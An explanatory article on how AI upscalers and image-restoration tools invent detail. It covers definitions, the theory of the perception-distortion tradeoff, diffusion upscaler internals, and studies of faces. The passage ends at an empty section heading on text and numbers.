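# Invented detail in AI image restoration, upscaling and enhancement

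## What image restoration does and what counts as invented detail

Image restoration estimates a clean picture from a degraded one. It includes removing noise, undoing blur, repairing old photographs, and super-resolution (upscaling), which produces an image with more pixels and apparently more detail than the input. Neural networks now do much of this work in phone cameras, photo editors and medical scanners. Their output often looks better than the input but contains things that were never in the scene, such as the wrong fabric texture or the wrong letter. Researchers call this hallucination. Invented detail, a plainer name for it, is realistic-looking content in the output that is absent from the real scene or contradicts it.

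It is hard to find out how much invented detail a tool adds when the user asks only for a better picture, because people looking at an enhanced image usually have no original to compare it with. Experimenters get around this by taking a good picture, the original or "ground truth", and degrading it on purpose.

### The forward model

Most research on the subject starts from one equation, which Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, write as

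y = A(x) + n

Here x is the original image, y is the degraded image the tool receives, and n is random noise. A is the forward model, the process that degraded the original, such as blurring, shrinking or an MRI machine's partial scan. Restoration has to estimate x from y, and A usually has no inverse.

Shrinking shows why. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, used about the simplest version there is, in which each pixel of the small image is the mean of a two-by-two block in the large one. Suppose a pixel in the small image has brightness 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The block behind it could have been any of these, reading the top row and then the bottom row:

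- 100, 100, 100, 100 (flat grey)
- 200, 0, 200, 0 (vertical stripes)
- 200, 200, 0, 0 (a horizontal edge)
- 40, 80, 120, 160 (a gradient)

An average brightness of 100 gives only one equation for the four unknown pixels in a two-by-two block. On a scale of 0 to 255, roughly 8.75 million combinations of whole-number brightnesses satisfy it, and with noise, blocks that average 99 or 101 are possible too. Published tests commonly enlarge images by four in each direction, so each input pixel corresponds to 16 unknown ones. Baker and Kanade enlarged faces by eight in each direction, from 12 by 16 pixels to 96 by 128.

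*Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) splits every image into a part that A preserves and a part that A erases. The striped block above is flat grey (100 everywhere) plus the pattern +100, −100, +100, −100. That pattern sums to zero, so averaging removes it. The patterns that A erases make up its null space, and a tool can add any of them to its output without changing what the output shrinks back to. The same arithmetic applies to colourisation, where one grey value replaces three colour values, and to damaged areas, where the pixels are missing. The paper treats an old photograph as a combination of all three problems.

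A restoration model fills in missing detail using a prior, which is what it has learned about how images usually look. Baker and Kanade took their prior from 596 aligned photographs of faces. Their method did much better than ordinary interpolation on faces, but worse on a mixed set of mostly outdoor scenes. They did not mean "hallucinated" pixels as a criticism, because hallucination was their goal. They also noted that enhancement adds no new information, but said that people would be much more confident about whether they had seen a face before if they were shown the enlarged version. They listed this as a benefit but did not test it.

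### Averaging the possible answers, or choosing one

Until the mid-2010s, researchers usually trained upscaling networks by regression, using pairs of small and large images and adjusting the network to minimise the mean squared error between its output and the large original. Suppose that a pixel of value 100 in the small image came half the time from the stripes 200, 0, 200, 0 and half the time from the same stripes shifted by one pixel, 0, 200, 0, 200. A network that always outputs the unshifted stripes is right half the time and wrong by 200 at every pixel the other half, for an average squared error of 20,000. A network that outputs flat grey is wrong by 100 at every pixel every time, for an average of 10,000. Training therefore pushes the network towards flat grey, even though it never occurred in the training photographs. In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative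 Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) explained that such networks blur because they output pixel-by-pixel averages of the plausible solutions.

One remedy for missing texture in upscaled images is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell upscaled images from real photographs, and the upscaling network learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator easily detects flat grey where a real photograph would have texture, so the upscaler learns to add some kind of texture there, such as stripes. In one test, human raters scored the results closer to real photographs than those of any earlier method tested. *PULSE* (2020) took the idea further by searching an image generator's possible outputs for a realistic picture that matches the input when shrunk.

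Most leading upscalers of recent years use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, using the input image as a guide. Different starting noise leads to different pictures, so one blurred photograph can yield several sharp versions that may all look real, though at most one can be exactly right.

The distinction between the two families is less clear than this suggests. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary convolutional network, which gives one fixed output for each input, to enlarge tiny handwritten digits. They had removed every 1, 3 and 4 from its training set. The network turned one 4 into a clean 9. When shrunk again, the 9 matched the low-resolution input to within the noise, and the average output across 51 slightly different noisy versions of the input was still a 9. A network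 trained without noise made no such mistake in the first 100 test images and handled the missing digits well, so the error evidently depended on the noise as well as the unfamiliar digits.

### Competing definitions

The 9 in that experiment passed the most obvious check, which is to degrade the output again and see whether the result matches the input. A restoration that passes this check has measurement consistency. In the noise-free case, only a perfectly consistent restoration could be the original, as *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) points out, but many consistent restorations differ from the original.

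Kim and colleagues use this check to classify hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination breaks measurement consistency, so it can be detected from the input alone. An extrinsic hallucination fits the input but is false, so detecting it requires the original or outside knowledge. If the true block was 200, 0, 200, 0, the input pixel is 100. An output of 150 everywhere shrinks to 150, which doesn't match the input, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. The shifted stripes, 0, 200, 0, 200, shrink to 100 and match the input, so they are an extrinsic one. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) had already drawn a similar distinction for scanners, noting that a map of errors in the measured part of an image requires no knowledge of the true object.

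The consistency check does little against extrinsic errors. Kim and colleagues planted false structures in brain scans and measured the error inside the altered patches. For extrinsic patches, the error against the original was 0.041, nearly twice the 0.022 of an ordinary reconstruction. But the error against the input was 0.003, half the ordinary 0.006, so a consistency check would have passed the fabricated anatomy more readily than the normal output. The check also requires knowing A. An experimenter knows A because they chose it, but anyone checking a security-camera frame or a family photograph has to guess it.

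Researchers also disagree about which differences count as hallucinations. In *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems*, Haltmeier and Hwang (2026) strictly define a hallucination as any added feature that contradicts the measurements, or that is consistent with them but not warranted by them alone. They call the first kind unacceptable and the second partly unavoidable, because every method has to put something in the null space. Read literally, this definition includes correct guesses as well as false ones, because it compares the output with the measurements rather than the scene.

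*VHA* (Ryou, Ha and colleagues, 2026) instead defines hallucination by comparing the restored image with the original. Hallucination includes any loss or alteration of evidence in the original and any content that the original does not support. Under this definition, smearing away a line of text during upscaling counts as hallucination even though nothing was added.

*Hallucination Score* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a more lenient definition. Content that could not plausibly have produced the low-resolution input is always a hallucination. Content that merely differs from the original counts as a hallucination only to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as anomalous. Changes of meaning and unpleasant distortions weigh most. Under this definition, a blurry output can be poor without containing any hallucination.

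Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, also leave out blur and missing texture. They sort the remaining errors by visibility. Type I errors are artifacts that a viewer can often spot in the output alone, and Type II errors are plausible but false details. Either type can be intrinsic or extrinsic, since a mangled hand (Type I) may fit the input perfectly and a well-drawn wrong digit (Type II) may contradict it.

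An upscaler might enlarge a small photograph of a car parked on grass, redrawing every blade in a new place and turning an 8 on the number plate into a 3. Shrinking the output would still reproduce the input. The lawn accounts for far more of the changed pixels than the digit. Under Haltmeier and Hwang's definition, both changes are hallucinations. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, the grass is fine as long as it looks like grass, but the digit is an error because it changes the plate number. A viewer would need the original to spot that error, since a neatly drawn 3 looks normal. Ryou and colleagues' method asks a vision-language model (an AI system that answers questions about pictures) about visible content. By that method the digit is clearly an error, but whether the lawn counts as one depends on how detailed the questions are. A question about the texture of the grass would get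 the same answer for both images.

Depending on the definition, the same output contains two errors or one, and someone without the original could find none. For a holiday picture, the lenient count seems sensible. Iagaru and colleagues call hallucination a fuzzy concept whose boundary has to be set for each application. Experts also disagree about the same images. When Kim and colleagues had two experts mark the hallucinated patches in 50 images, the experts' agreement was 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Rates of invented detail from two studies are comparable only if the studies use the same definition, and often they do not.

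### A precedent without AI

Software can swap digits in an image without using a neural network. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German computer scientist David Kriesel describes scanning a construction plan in July 2013 and getting back wrong floor areas in clean type. One room measured about 22 square metres, but the much larger room next to it was labelled 14. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85. These errors occurred with text recognition switched off. The scanner's compression software cut each page into small patches, stored one copy of any patches it treated as identical, and reused that copy across the page, so an 8 could replace a 6.

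Xerox first pointed to a notice in its manuals about character substitution and recommended the factory settings. According to a correction in HuffPost's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*, the company said at that stage that the fault affected scanning but not photocopying, and that users would have to change two settings to reproduce it. Kriesel disproved the claim about settings on 9 August by reproducing the fault at the recommended compression level and a higher resolution than Xerox had specified. By 12 August Xerox had confirmed an eight-year-old bug that could alter numbers in every compression mode. It began releasing patches for hundreds of thousands of machines on 22 August.

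The cause differs from that of super-resolution because many of the digits were legible on the paper and the software discarded that information. The effect on a reader is much the same, though, because someone who would recheck a smudged 6 has no obvious reason to recheck a crisp 8 in its place.

### What the standard scores compute

Researchers rarely inspect thousands of outputs by eye and instead rely on automatic scores. Full-reference metrics compare the output with the original, so they work only when an original exists.

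- **PSNR** (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is the mean squared error turned into decibels, with higher values for smaller errors. Flat grey in place of the true stripes scores 8.1 decibels and the shifted stripes score 2.1, so a network trained to minimise squared error is also trained to maximise PSNR.
- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast instead of single pixels. A score of 1 means identical images.
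- **LPIPS** passes both images through a trained neural network and measures how far apart their internal representations are. Lower is better.

No-reference metrics such as MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA estimate quality from the output alone. MUSIQ is a network trained on people's quality ratings, and CLIP-IQA measures whether an image matches a phrase like "good photo" better than one like "bad photo". Because they don't compare the output with the original, they can't be used to tell whether a sharp detail is accurate.

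Ren and colleagues ran five upscalers on about 3,000 test images and added their own score, in which the AI model GPT-4o rates hallucination in each output from 1 (severe) to 5 (little or none). One upscaler, bicubic interpolation, is a fixed formula with no learned prior; another, Swin2SR, is a regression network; and the other three are diffusion models.

| Upscaler | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | MUSIQ | Hallucination Score |
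|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | 25.04 | 0.634 | 0.704 | 19.86 | 4.67 |
| Swin2SR | 25.75 | 0.681 | 0.473 | 44.37 | 3.38 |
| StableSR | 23.26 | 0.573 | 0.311 | 65.92 | 3.36 |
| SeeSR | 23.68 | 0.604 | 0.319 | 68.67 | 2.99 |
| PASD | 23.55 | 0.598 | 0.369 | 65.54 | 2.54 |

The formula that adds nothing has the least hallucination and by far the lowest MUSIQ score, while the diffusion models lead on MUSIQ and LPIPS but trail on PSNR. However, the regression network and StableSR have nearly the same hallucination scores, 3.38 and 3.36, so a user cannot tell from an upscaler's family how much detail it will invent. Tests against human raters are needed to show how well any of these scores tracks invention.

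## Mathematical results: why some detail has to be guessed

Better engineering can shrink the gap that Ren and colleagues measured between realistic looks and pixel accuracy, but no method can close it once the input has lost enough information. Several groups have proved versions of this since 2017. They define a good picture differently and make different assumptions about which pictures can occur, and what "unavoidable" means in practice depends on both.

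A small example is enough to compare them. Let the image be a single random number X from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, or N(0,1) for short. The camera adds noise W from an identical curve, so the input is Y = X + W. Suppose Y is 1.2. Signal and noise are equally strong, so on average half of the reading is signal, and the originals that could have produced it follow a bell curve, called the posterior, centred on 0.6 with variance 0.5. The posterior's centre, Y/2, is the guess with the lowest possible mean squared error, 0.5.

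Y/2 has a flaw that only shows over many images. The originals have variance 1 but the outputs have variance 0.5, so the outputs bunch too closely around zero. Similarly, a set of blurred photographs has too few strong edges.

### The price of looking real

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved a theorem about this flaw that covers all restoration methods. They define distortion as the average difference between a method's output and the original image, under any measure of difference. They measure perceptual quality by the distance between the distribution of the method's outputs and the distribution of natural images. If that distance is zero, an observer who sees one image at a time can do no better than chance at telling restored images from natural ones.

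The theorem assumes that the degradation loses information and that the method has only the degraded image to work with. Under these assumptions, the best possible combinations of distortion and realism form a curve. A method close to this curve can reduce distortion only by making its output look less real, and vice versa. For most ways of measuring the distance, the curve is also convex, so the last improvements in either quality require the largest losses in the other.

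Changing the distortion measure does not remove the conflict. Blau and Michaeli proved that if a measure has a single best method, minimising it does not reliably produce realistic results. Even if it does for one problem, some arbitrarily small change to the problem makes it fail. They also gave an example that involves no averaging. They built mosaics of 100 tiles, mostly handwritten digits with about one tile in eleven blank, added noise, and had a program choose the most probable original for each tile, which avoids blending digits. As the noise rose, the program chose more blank tiles, so the mosaic as a whole stopped resembling the originals.

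When distortion means squared error, perfect quality requires at most twice the lowest achievable error, a loss of no more than 3 decibels of PSNR. A method can always achieve perfect quality within this limit by picking a random value from the posterior. For Y = 1.2, that means a random number from the curve centred on 0.6. Over many images, the outputs then have variance 1, like the originals. The error is 1.0, with 0.5 from the original's scatter around the centre and 0.5 from the output's own scatter.

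Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact price between the two ends:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

P is the largest distance from the originals' distribution that the user will accept. It is a Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. D* is the error of the best average guess, and P* is the distance between that guess's distribution and the originals'. The formula requires finite means and variances, and otherwise depends on the images and the degradation only through D* and P*.

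In the example, D* is 0.5. For two bell curves with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so P* = 1 − 0.707 = 0.293. The lowest error at perfect quality (P = 0) is therefore 0.5 + 0.293², or about 0.586. The method that achieves it scales the best guess up from Y/2 to Y/√2, so when Y is 1.2 it gives 0.85 instead of 0.6. Its outputs have variance 1, and it avoids most of the extra error of the random draw. Freirich and colleagues concluded that sampling from the posterior, which many diffusion-based tools try to do, is often not the most accurate way to produce realistic images.

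They also proved that weighted averages of the two extreme methods' outputs give every point in between. Halfway between Y/2 and Y/√2, the error is 0.521. They tested this on real upscalers, blending the outputs of EDSR, a regression network, with those of ESRGAN, a GAN. One blend had a better perceptual score than SRGAN, an older GAN, with about the same root-mean-square error (18.15 against 18.09). Other methods, such as the one in *Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026), build the choice between low error and perceptual quality into a single network.

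Stretching works here because Y carries some information about X. Suppose the image also has a second number, again from N(0,1), which the camera does not record. The best guess for it is 0, with an error of 1. Stretching 0 leaves it at 0, so a method can match the originals' statistics only by outputting a random number, which raises the error to 2, the full doubling. Upscaling involves many unrecorded numbers. Freirich and colleagues showed that for Gaussian images (the many-pixel version of the bell curve), when the input has fewer dimensions than the original, a linear method can reach perfect quality only by adding random noise unrelated to the input, which is literally invented detail.

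Both groups checked their theory against existing upscalers. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 using six distortion measures, and in every plot the corner for methods that were both accurate and realistic was empty. Freirich and colleagues plotted 12 and drew in the limit that their formula predicts. To calculate it, they had to treat EDSR, the most accurate of the 12, as if it produced the best average guess possible, so a more accurate network would move the limit. The theorem guarantees that some of the corner is out of reach, but these plots can only estimate how much.

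### Judging each output against its input

Blau and Michaeli point out that, by their definition, a tool that ignored its input and returned random, unrelated photographs would have perfect perceptual quality. In the example, such a tool outputs a new random number from N(0,1) each time and has an error of 2.0.

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, where the outputs for each input must be distributed like the originals that could have produced that input. In effect, the observer sees the degraded picture beside the restored one. Random photographs fail this test. The stretched guess Y/√2 also fails, because its output is always 0.707 times the input, whereas the ratio varies in true pairs. Any method that gives one fixed output per input fails in the same way.

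Cohen and colleagues also replaced distortion with uncertainty, which they measure by entropy power. Entropy describes how widely a random quantity spreads. Entropy power converts it into the variance of a bell curve with the same entropy, so for the single number in the example it is simply the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original given the input, N(X|Y). Here it is 0.5. The function they study is

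U(P) = the smallest N(X̂ − X | Y) among methods whose quality, judged input by input, is within P of perfect

where X̂ is the output. For one family of quality measures, they proved that U(P) is at least η(P) times the inherent uncertainty, where η falls from 2 at perfect quality towards 1 as the quality requirement loosens. The factor of two has a short explanation. A method with perfect quality in this sense outputs a second, independent draw from the posterior. Its error is the difference between two independent draws, and a standard inequality says that the entropy power of such a difference is at least the sum of the two entropy powers. For bell curves it is exactly the sum, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. For other distributions it can be more.

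| Output | Mean squared error | Uncertainty | Matches the originals overall | Matches the possible originals for each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y/2, the best average guess | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | No |
| Y/√2, the stretched guess | 0.586 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Random draw from the posterior | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Random draw that ignores Y | 2.0 | 1.5 | Yes | No |

Perfect quality therefore means an error of 0.586 if viewers see only the outputs, like someone scrolling through a photo album, and 1.0 if they also have the inputs, like an analyst with the original security footage. A single posterior draw is further from the truth, on average, than the stretched guess. But because the tool samples from the posterior, running it several times gives a fair picture of the alternatives.

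Cohen and colleagues treat uncertainty and hallucination as nearly the same thing, but the table is a reason to doubt this. Y/2 and Y/√2 have the same uncertainty, although only Y/√2 is scaled to make its output look real. A tool that output 7 for every input would also have an uncertainty of 0.5, because a constant shift does not widen the spread of the errors. Every tool with one fixed output per input, including the convolutional network that turned a handwritten 4 into a 9, has the minimum possible uncertainty, however wrong it is.

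Entropy also doesn't depend on what the uncertain details mean. Suppose a picture shows a car parked on a lawn, and one number sets the texture of the grass while another sets the shape of a digit on the number plate. If the input leaves a variance of 1 in the grass and 0.01 in the digit, and both follow independent bell curves, the entropy power is √(1 × 0.01) = 0.1. If the variances are swapped, so that the grass is nearly certain and the digit is a guess, the entropy power is still 0.1. Mean squared error doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since the total is 1.01 in both. They are very different under Ren and colleagues' definition, which gives most weight to changes of meaning. Similarly, a bound on entropy limits the total guesswork in a picture of a face, but all of that guesswork could be in the skin texture or in the shape of the nose.

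The bound also assumes that all the entropies are finite, which is not true when an image is shrunk without noise. If the average of a two-by-two block is known exactly, the possible blocks have no spread in one of their four directions. Entropy power in effect multiplies the spreads together, so it is zero even though the blocks can still vary widely in the other three directions. The bound is twice the entropy power, so it is also zero and rules nothing out. With some noise in the input, the bound is positive again, but its size then depends on the noise as well as on the missing detail.

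In experiments on upscaling and filling in missing regions, Cohen and colleagues again found no method with both high quality and low uncertainty. They could not reliably compute the entropy power of whole images, so their main plots show an upper bound on it, calculated from how the errors vary together. They also argue that the tradeoff gets more severe as images get larger. For a total divergence of 1 from perfect quality, their multiplier η is 1.04 in one dimension, 1.75 in 100 and 1.97 in 10,000. But η depends only on the divergence per dimension, so it stays the same if a tool's divergence grows in proportion to image size, which is at least as natural an assumption as a fixed total.

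### What the input fixes and what the prior supplies

These theorems describe averages over whole images and do not show where in a picture the guesswork lies. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* locates it for scanners by splitting each image into a part that the measurements determine and a part that the prior has to supply.

The second part contains the strict null space (the patterns that the forward model erases completely) and also the patterns that the scanner records too faintly to be useful. Suppose the camera in the example records the second number at one-hundredth of its strength, with added noise of variance 1. Multiplying the reading by 100 restores the signal but gives an error variance of 10,000, whereas a blind guess of 0 has an error of only 1. The user therefore chooses a tolerance, and the prior fills in any pattern whose recovery would magnify the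 noise beyond it.

The method then makes two maps of false detail. For the measured part, it compares the tool's output with a plain reconstruction from the data alone. For the unmeasured part, it has to compare the output with the original, because there are no data to check against. Under this definition, the plain reconstruction has no hallucinations because it leaves the unmeasured part empty, though it may still look poor.

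The researchers tried this with a simulated MRI scanner that collected about a third of the usual data. They trained a neural network on 2,500 adult brain scans and compared it with two methods that use no training images. On other adult scans, the network made visibly smaller errors in the unmeasured part than either of those methods. On scans of children with epilepsy, which also came from different machines, the network lost that advantage and produced false structures. A learned prior can therefore reduce false detail when the new images resemble the training images and introduce it when they do not.

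One false structure in the adult test appeared in the output of all three methods. The split showed that it came from noise in the simulated measurements, not from any prior, which an ordinary map of errors would not have shown. The researchers acknowledge that some of the false texture in their maps might not mislead anyone making a particular diagnosis. They suggest filtering the maps for features that matter to the task. In the study, they smoothed each map, kept the strongest 5 per cent of values and dropped small regions. They don't claim this filter is optimal, and a different task would need a different one.

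### When a false detail must appear

Iagaru and colleagues ask under what conditions a method must put a specific false detail into a picture. Their work extends a theorem by Nina Gottschling and co-authors and does not use probabilities. They start from a set of possible images and a limit on the size of the noise. Two images are confusable if both could have produced the same input. The worst-case kernel size is the largest distance between any two confusable images.

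When two images produce the same input, every possible method has a worst-case error of at least half the distance between them, because whatever it outputs for that input is at least that far from one of the two images.

The running example needs a change before this applies, because bell curves have unlimited tails. Any X could in principle have produced any Y, so the kernel size is infinite. Suppose instead that X lies between −3 and 3 and that the noise is always smaller than 1. Two originals can then share an input if they are less than 2 apart, so the kernel size is 2 and every method is wrong by about 1 or more in its worst case. If the camera stays the same but the only originals that occur are −3, 0 and 3, no two can share an input, so the kernel size is zero and a method could restore every image perfectly. If the noise can reach 2, then 0 and 3 can share an input and the kernel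 size rises to 3.

The handwritten digits roughly followed this pattern. Shrinking them erases information, but no two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image. Without noise, the kernel size was therefore zero, which fits the clean results of the network trained without noise. As Iagaru and colleagues raised the noise to 0.3 and then to 0.6 on their scale, the kernel size grew, and the false digits became more numerous and more severe.

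This error is called detail transfer. It occurs when a method's output is close to the original image x plus a detail that x lacks, and that false version would also pass as a realistic image. The paper's main theorem concerns methods whose outputs are always realistic and always consistent with the input. Such a method transfers a false detail to x exactly when it is too accurate on the image that really has the detail. For example, if the small versions of a 4 and a 9 differ by less than the noise, some noisy inputs could have come from either. A network that reliably restores the 9 from those inputs must also turn the 4 into a 9, because the input is the same in both cases. The result is useful in practice because a tester can look for this excessive accuracy without knowing the true original.

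A second theorem covers methods that give one output or several nearly identical ones. If such a method's outputs are realistic and consistent, then for any ambiguous input there is some original and some noise for which it transfers a false detail. The detail can be nearly half as large as the spread of the possible originals. Very stable methods, whose output hardly changes when the noise does, have the same problem, so training a network on noisy inputs to make it more stable does not prevent it.

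The definition needs human judgement to be useful. In the digit experiment, the false 9 counted as a detail of size up to 0.90 per pixel in the area that differed. But a correctly restored 7 also met the definition, at sizes up to 0.37, because its stroke differed slightly.

Iagaru and colleagues tested individual details in MRI and satellite images. They cut a detail out of one image, removed the part that the measurements would have recorded, and pasted the rest into another image. If the result still looks realistic, the measurements are not enough to tell whether the detail is there.

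In simulated brain scans that left out most of the data, this worked for small blood vessels and for a cyst of the pineal gland. The reconstruction network produced nearly the same picture whether or not the original contained the cyst, and neither picture showed it. A larger mass left a clear trace in the measurements, and the pasted remainder no longer looked like the original mass. A consistent method could not have invented that mass from that input.

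The contrast was even clearer in satellite images that a diffusion model enlarged by four in each direction. It was impossible to tell from the small input image whether certain buildings were in good repair. When the researchers tried to erase a group of houses in the same way, the houses only blurred. The small image contained evidence of them, so any method consistent with it would have to put something like houses there.

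They also measured how close the errors of real methods come to the theoretical minimum. For about 160,000 small patches of satellite imagery, the diffusion model's worst errors were close to this minimum. This suggests that the model produced outputs near the middle of the possible answers instead of picking one of them, which is not how people usually describe diffusion models. For 1,686 pairs of brain scans with swapped ventricles (fluid-filled spaces), the network's errors were usually above the minimum but of the same order of magnitude.

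All these figures depend on which images the researchers allow. For the satellite patches, they searched their data for images that could share an input. The same search failed for the brain scans because, among more than 16,500 slices, even the closest pairs of measurements were different enough for the network to tell them apart. The researchers therefore made confusable pairs by pasting. A finite collection can only underestimate the ambiguity, since adding images can reveal new confusable pairs but never remove old ones. The estimated floor is therefore a valid minimum if every image in the collection really could occur, but it doesn't guarantee that errors stay small. The main theorems also require a method's outputs to belong to the set of realistic images, and there is no general way to verify this. The pasting test, like the consistency check, needs a known forward model, which must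 also be linear.

### How much invention is forced

These results show that a tool that has lost information and must return a single realistic picture will sometimes return a false one. They don't show that every enhancement tool must invent detail. A tool can instead leave the uncertain areas blurred, as Y/2 does, or show several different answers, though neither option attracts many customers to photo apps. Blurring also doesn't avoid hallucination under every definition, since Ryou and colleagues count a smeared line of text as hallucination.

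Iagaru and colleagues' second theorem also guarantees only that a false detail exists for some original and some noise. It doesn't give the rate at which false details occur. A tool that satisfies the theorem's conditions could fail on one photograph in a million or on half of them, and only experiments can show which.

Less detail has to be guessed as the input improves, and the amount falls quickly. If the noise variance in the running example falls from 1 to 0.01, the best average guess has an error of 0.0099. The stretched guess has the same error to four decimal places, and a random draw from the posterior has an error of only 0.0198. Enlarging a clean photograph still means guessing the fine texture that the camera never recorded. But when a tool changes a clearly legible word or alters a face that was already sharp, missing information can't explain the change, so the tool must be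 the cause.

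## Experiments with a known original: how upscalers change faces, text and objects

To measure how often a tool invents detail, researchers take a sharp photograph, damage a copy, let the tool restore it and compare the result with the original. Most recent studies damage the copies with software published alongside Real-ESRGAN, a 2021 upscaler. The software blurs and resizes the picture, adds noise and compresses it as a JPEG, all at random strengths, then repeats the sequence. Other studies use RealSR and DRealSR, two collections of real photographs that pair each poor picture with a better one of the same scene.

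Pixel scores such as PSNR and SSIM are not enough to compare an upscaled image with its original. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *TGSR* that a wrong word changes so few pixels in a 512-by-512 image that it barely affects either score. Researchers therefore often run face-recognition software on faces and text-reading software on signs, or ask people what looks wrong.

### Inside a diffusion upscaler

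Many current upscalers adapt Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions and learned to do so from billions of captioned images. SeeSR is a typical example. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the blurred input into a smaller grid of numbers.
2. A tagging network guesses what the input shows and outputs words such as "building", "water" and "tower". Other upscalers use a captioning program or a vision-language model for this.
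3. Starting from a grid of random noise, the main network predicts and removes a little noise at a time, over 50 steps, using both the input and the tags as guides.
4. A decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels.

The tags are a weak point because the tagger sees only the blurred picture. In *SRSR* (2025), Chen, Abdolshah and colleagues show a photograph of a man with a gun for which the tagger wrongly returned "camouflage". SeeSR then covered an area of stones with camouflage-like patterns. *Chain-of-Zoom* (2025) describes an upscaler that depends even more on such guesses, enlarging pictures by up to 256 times and using a vision-language model to identify what a zoomed-in crop contains. For one crop, the model answered only "feathers". At full magnification, an output 512 pixels wide covers just two pixels of the original photograph's width, so the input contains very little information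 that could correct a wrong answer.

Even a correct tag can affect the wrong part of the picture. At each position in the grid, the network calculates a score for how well each word fits and converts the scores into weights:

weight of a word = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all words

If "building", "water" and "tower" score 2, 1 and 0 at some position, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1, so three words that fit equally badly each get a third. Real prompts also contain punctuation, padding and an end marker, but the end marker can carry a summary of the whole prompt, so weight on it can still bring in the text's meaning. Chen and colleagues found that "bird" affected a stone, which gained wing-like marks, and "water" affected part of a building, which came out looking like water.

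The upscaler then amplifies whatever the text contributes. At each step, it predicts the noise once with the text and once without, and combines the two predictions:

prediction used = prediction without text + s × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

If the prediction for one number in the grid is 0.2 without text and 0.3 with it, a strength s of 1 gives 0.3 and a strength of 5 gives 0.7. Normally the same s applies everywhere, including places that no tag describes.

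Chen and colleagues tested these causes separately on the RealSR photographs. Confining each tag to its own region raised SeeSR's PSNR by 0.09 decibels, and also switching off text guidance wherever no tag applied raised it by another 1.13. On average, most of the measured damage therefore came from text guidance in places that the text did not describe. Blur can also raise PSNR, so part of this gain could reflect less detail of any kind. LPIPS improved on both sets of real photographs, which suggests that some of the removed detail was wrong, but it got slightly worse on the artificially damaged set. Chen and colleagues also argue that a wrong tag does more harm than a missing one. Their averages support this only weakly, since putting the unmatched tags back lowered PSNR by about 0.01 decibels, though one patch of false camouflage would barely change an average over whole images.

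When neither the input nor the tags determine a detail, the random starting noise does. Training is another source of error, because upscalers learn mostly from artificially damaged pictures and may handle other kinds of damage badly. *Towards True Detail Restoration for Super-Resolution* (Lyapustin, Kirillova and colleagues, 2022) ranked 32 upscalers, nearly all from before the diffusion era, by how accurately they restored edges. DBVSR came first when the researchers shrank the footage the same way as in the model's training, but eleventh when they blurred the footage before shrinking it. ESRGAN fell from third to sixteenth.

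### Faces

In the best-known failure with a face, in June 2020, people ran PULSE on a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama and got a sharp portrait of a white man. The portrait could still match the input when shrunk again, which made it an extrinsic hallucination. People noticed the error only because they already knew whose face it was. The developers acknowledged that PULSE produced white faces much more often than others and suspected that the photographs used to train its face generator were the cause.

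Later studies measure this kind of error with face-recognition networks, usually one called ArcFace. It turns each face into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity between the lists for the original and restored faces, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. By such measures, good-looking restorations are often a poor match for the person. *FaceMe* (2025) reports that eight earlier face restorers either left many artifacts or produced clean faces that did not match the original's identity. In *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* (2025), CodeFormer and DiffBIR, which work from the damaged picture alone, tended to score well on the image-quality measures LPIPS and MUSIQ, but they preserved identity less well than tools that also receive another photograph of the same person.

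Both papers promote a new tool of the second kind, but extra photographs plausibly do help. The tool in *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* could produce a face very close to the original even when the input was almost unrecognisable, and it did better with more reference photographs. In such cases the likeness must have come largely from the references. Given a photograph of the wrong person, such a tool would presumably produce a convincing picture of that person.

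When there is no original, researchers can compare the restored face with the damaged input instead, as *LAFR* (2025) does for photographs from the web. The ArcFace score drops if the output drifts towards a different person, but *LAFR* warns that a high score does not guarantee the same identity, because the input is itself degraded. The paper also warns against training a restorer to maximise the score. In its tests, doing so improved the score but made the pictures worse, because ArcFace is designed to ignore lighting, pose and texture, which a restorer has to get right.

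A face could therefore lose a scar and still get a high identity score. *IConFace* (2026) tests for this with 167 moles, scars and other marks that people had checked in the original photographs. A vision-language model judged whether each mark was still visible in the right place, and a person reviewed every judgement. The paper's own tool, which also uses reference photographs, kept 160 of the 167, the highest rate of any method compared. However, the test checks only the listed marks, so a tool could add a new mole elsewhere on the face without lowering its score.

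### Text and numbers

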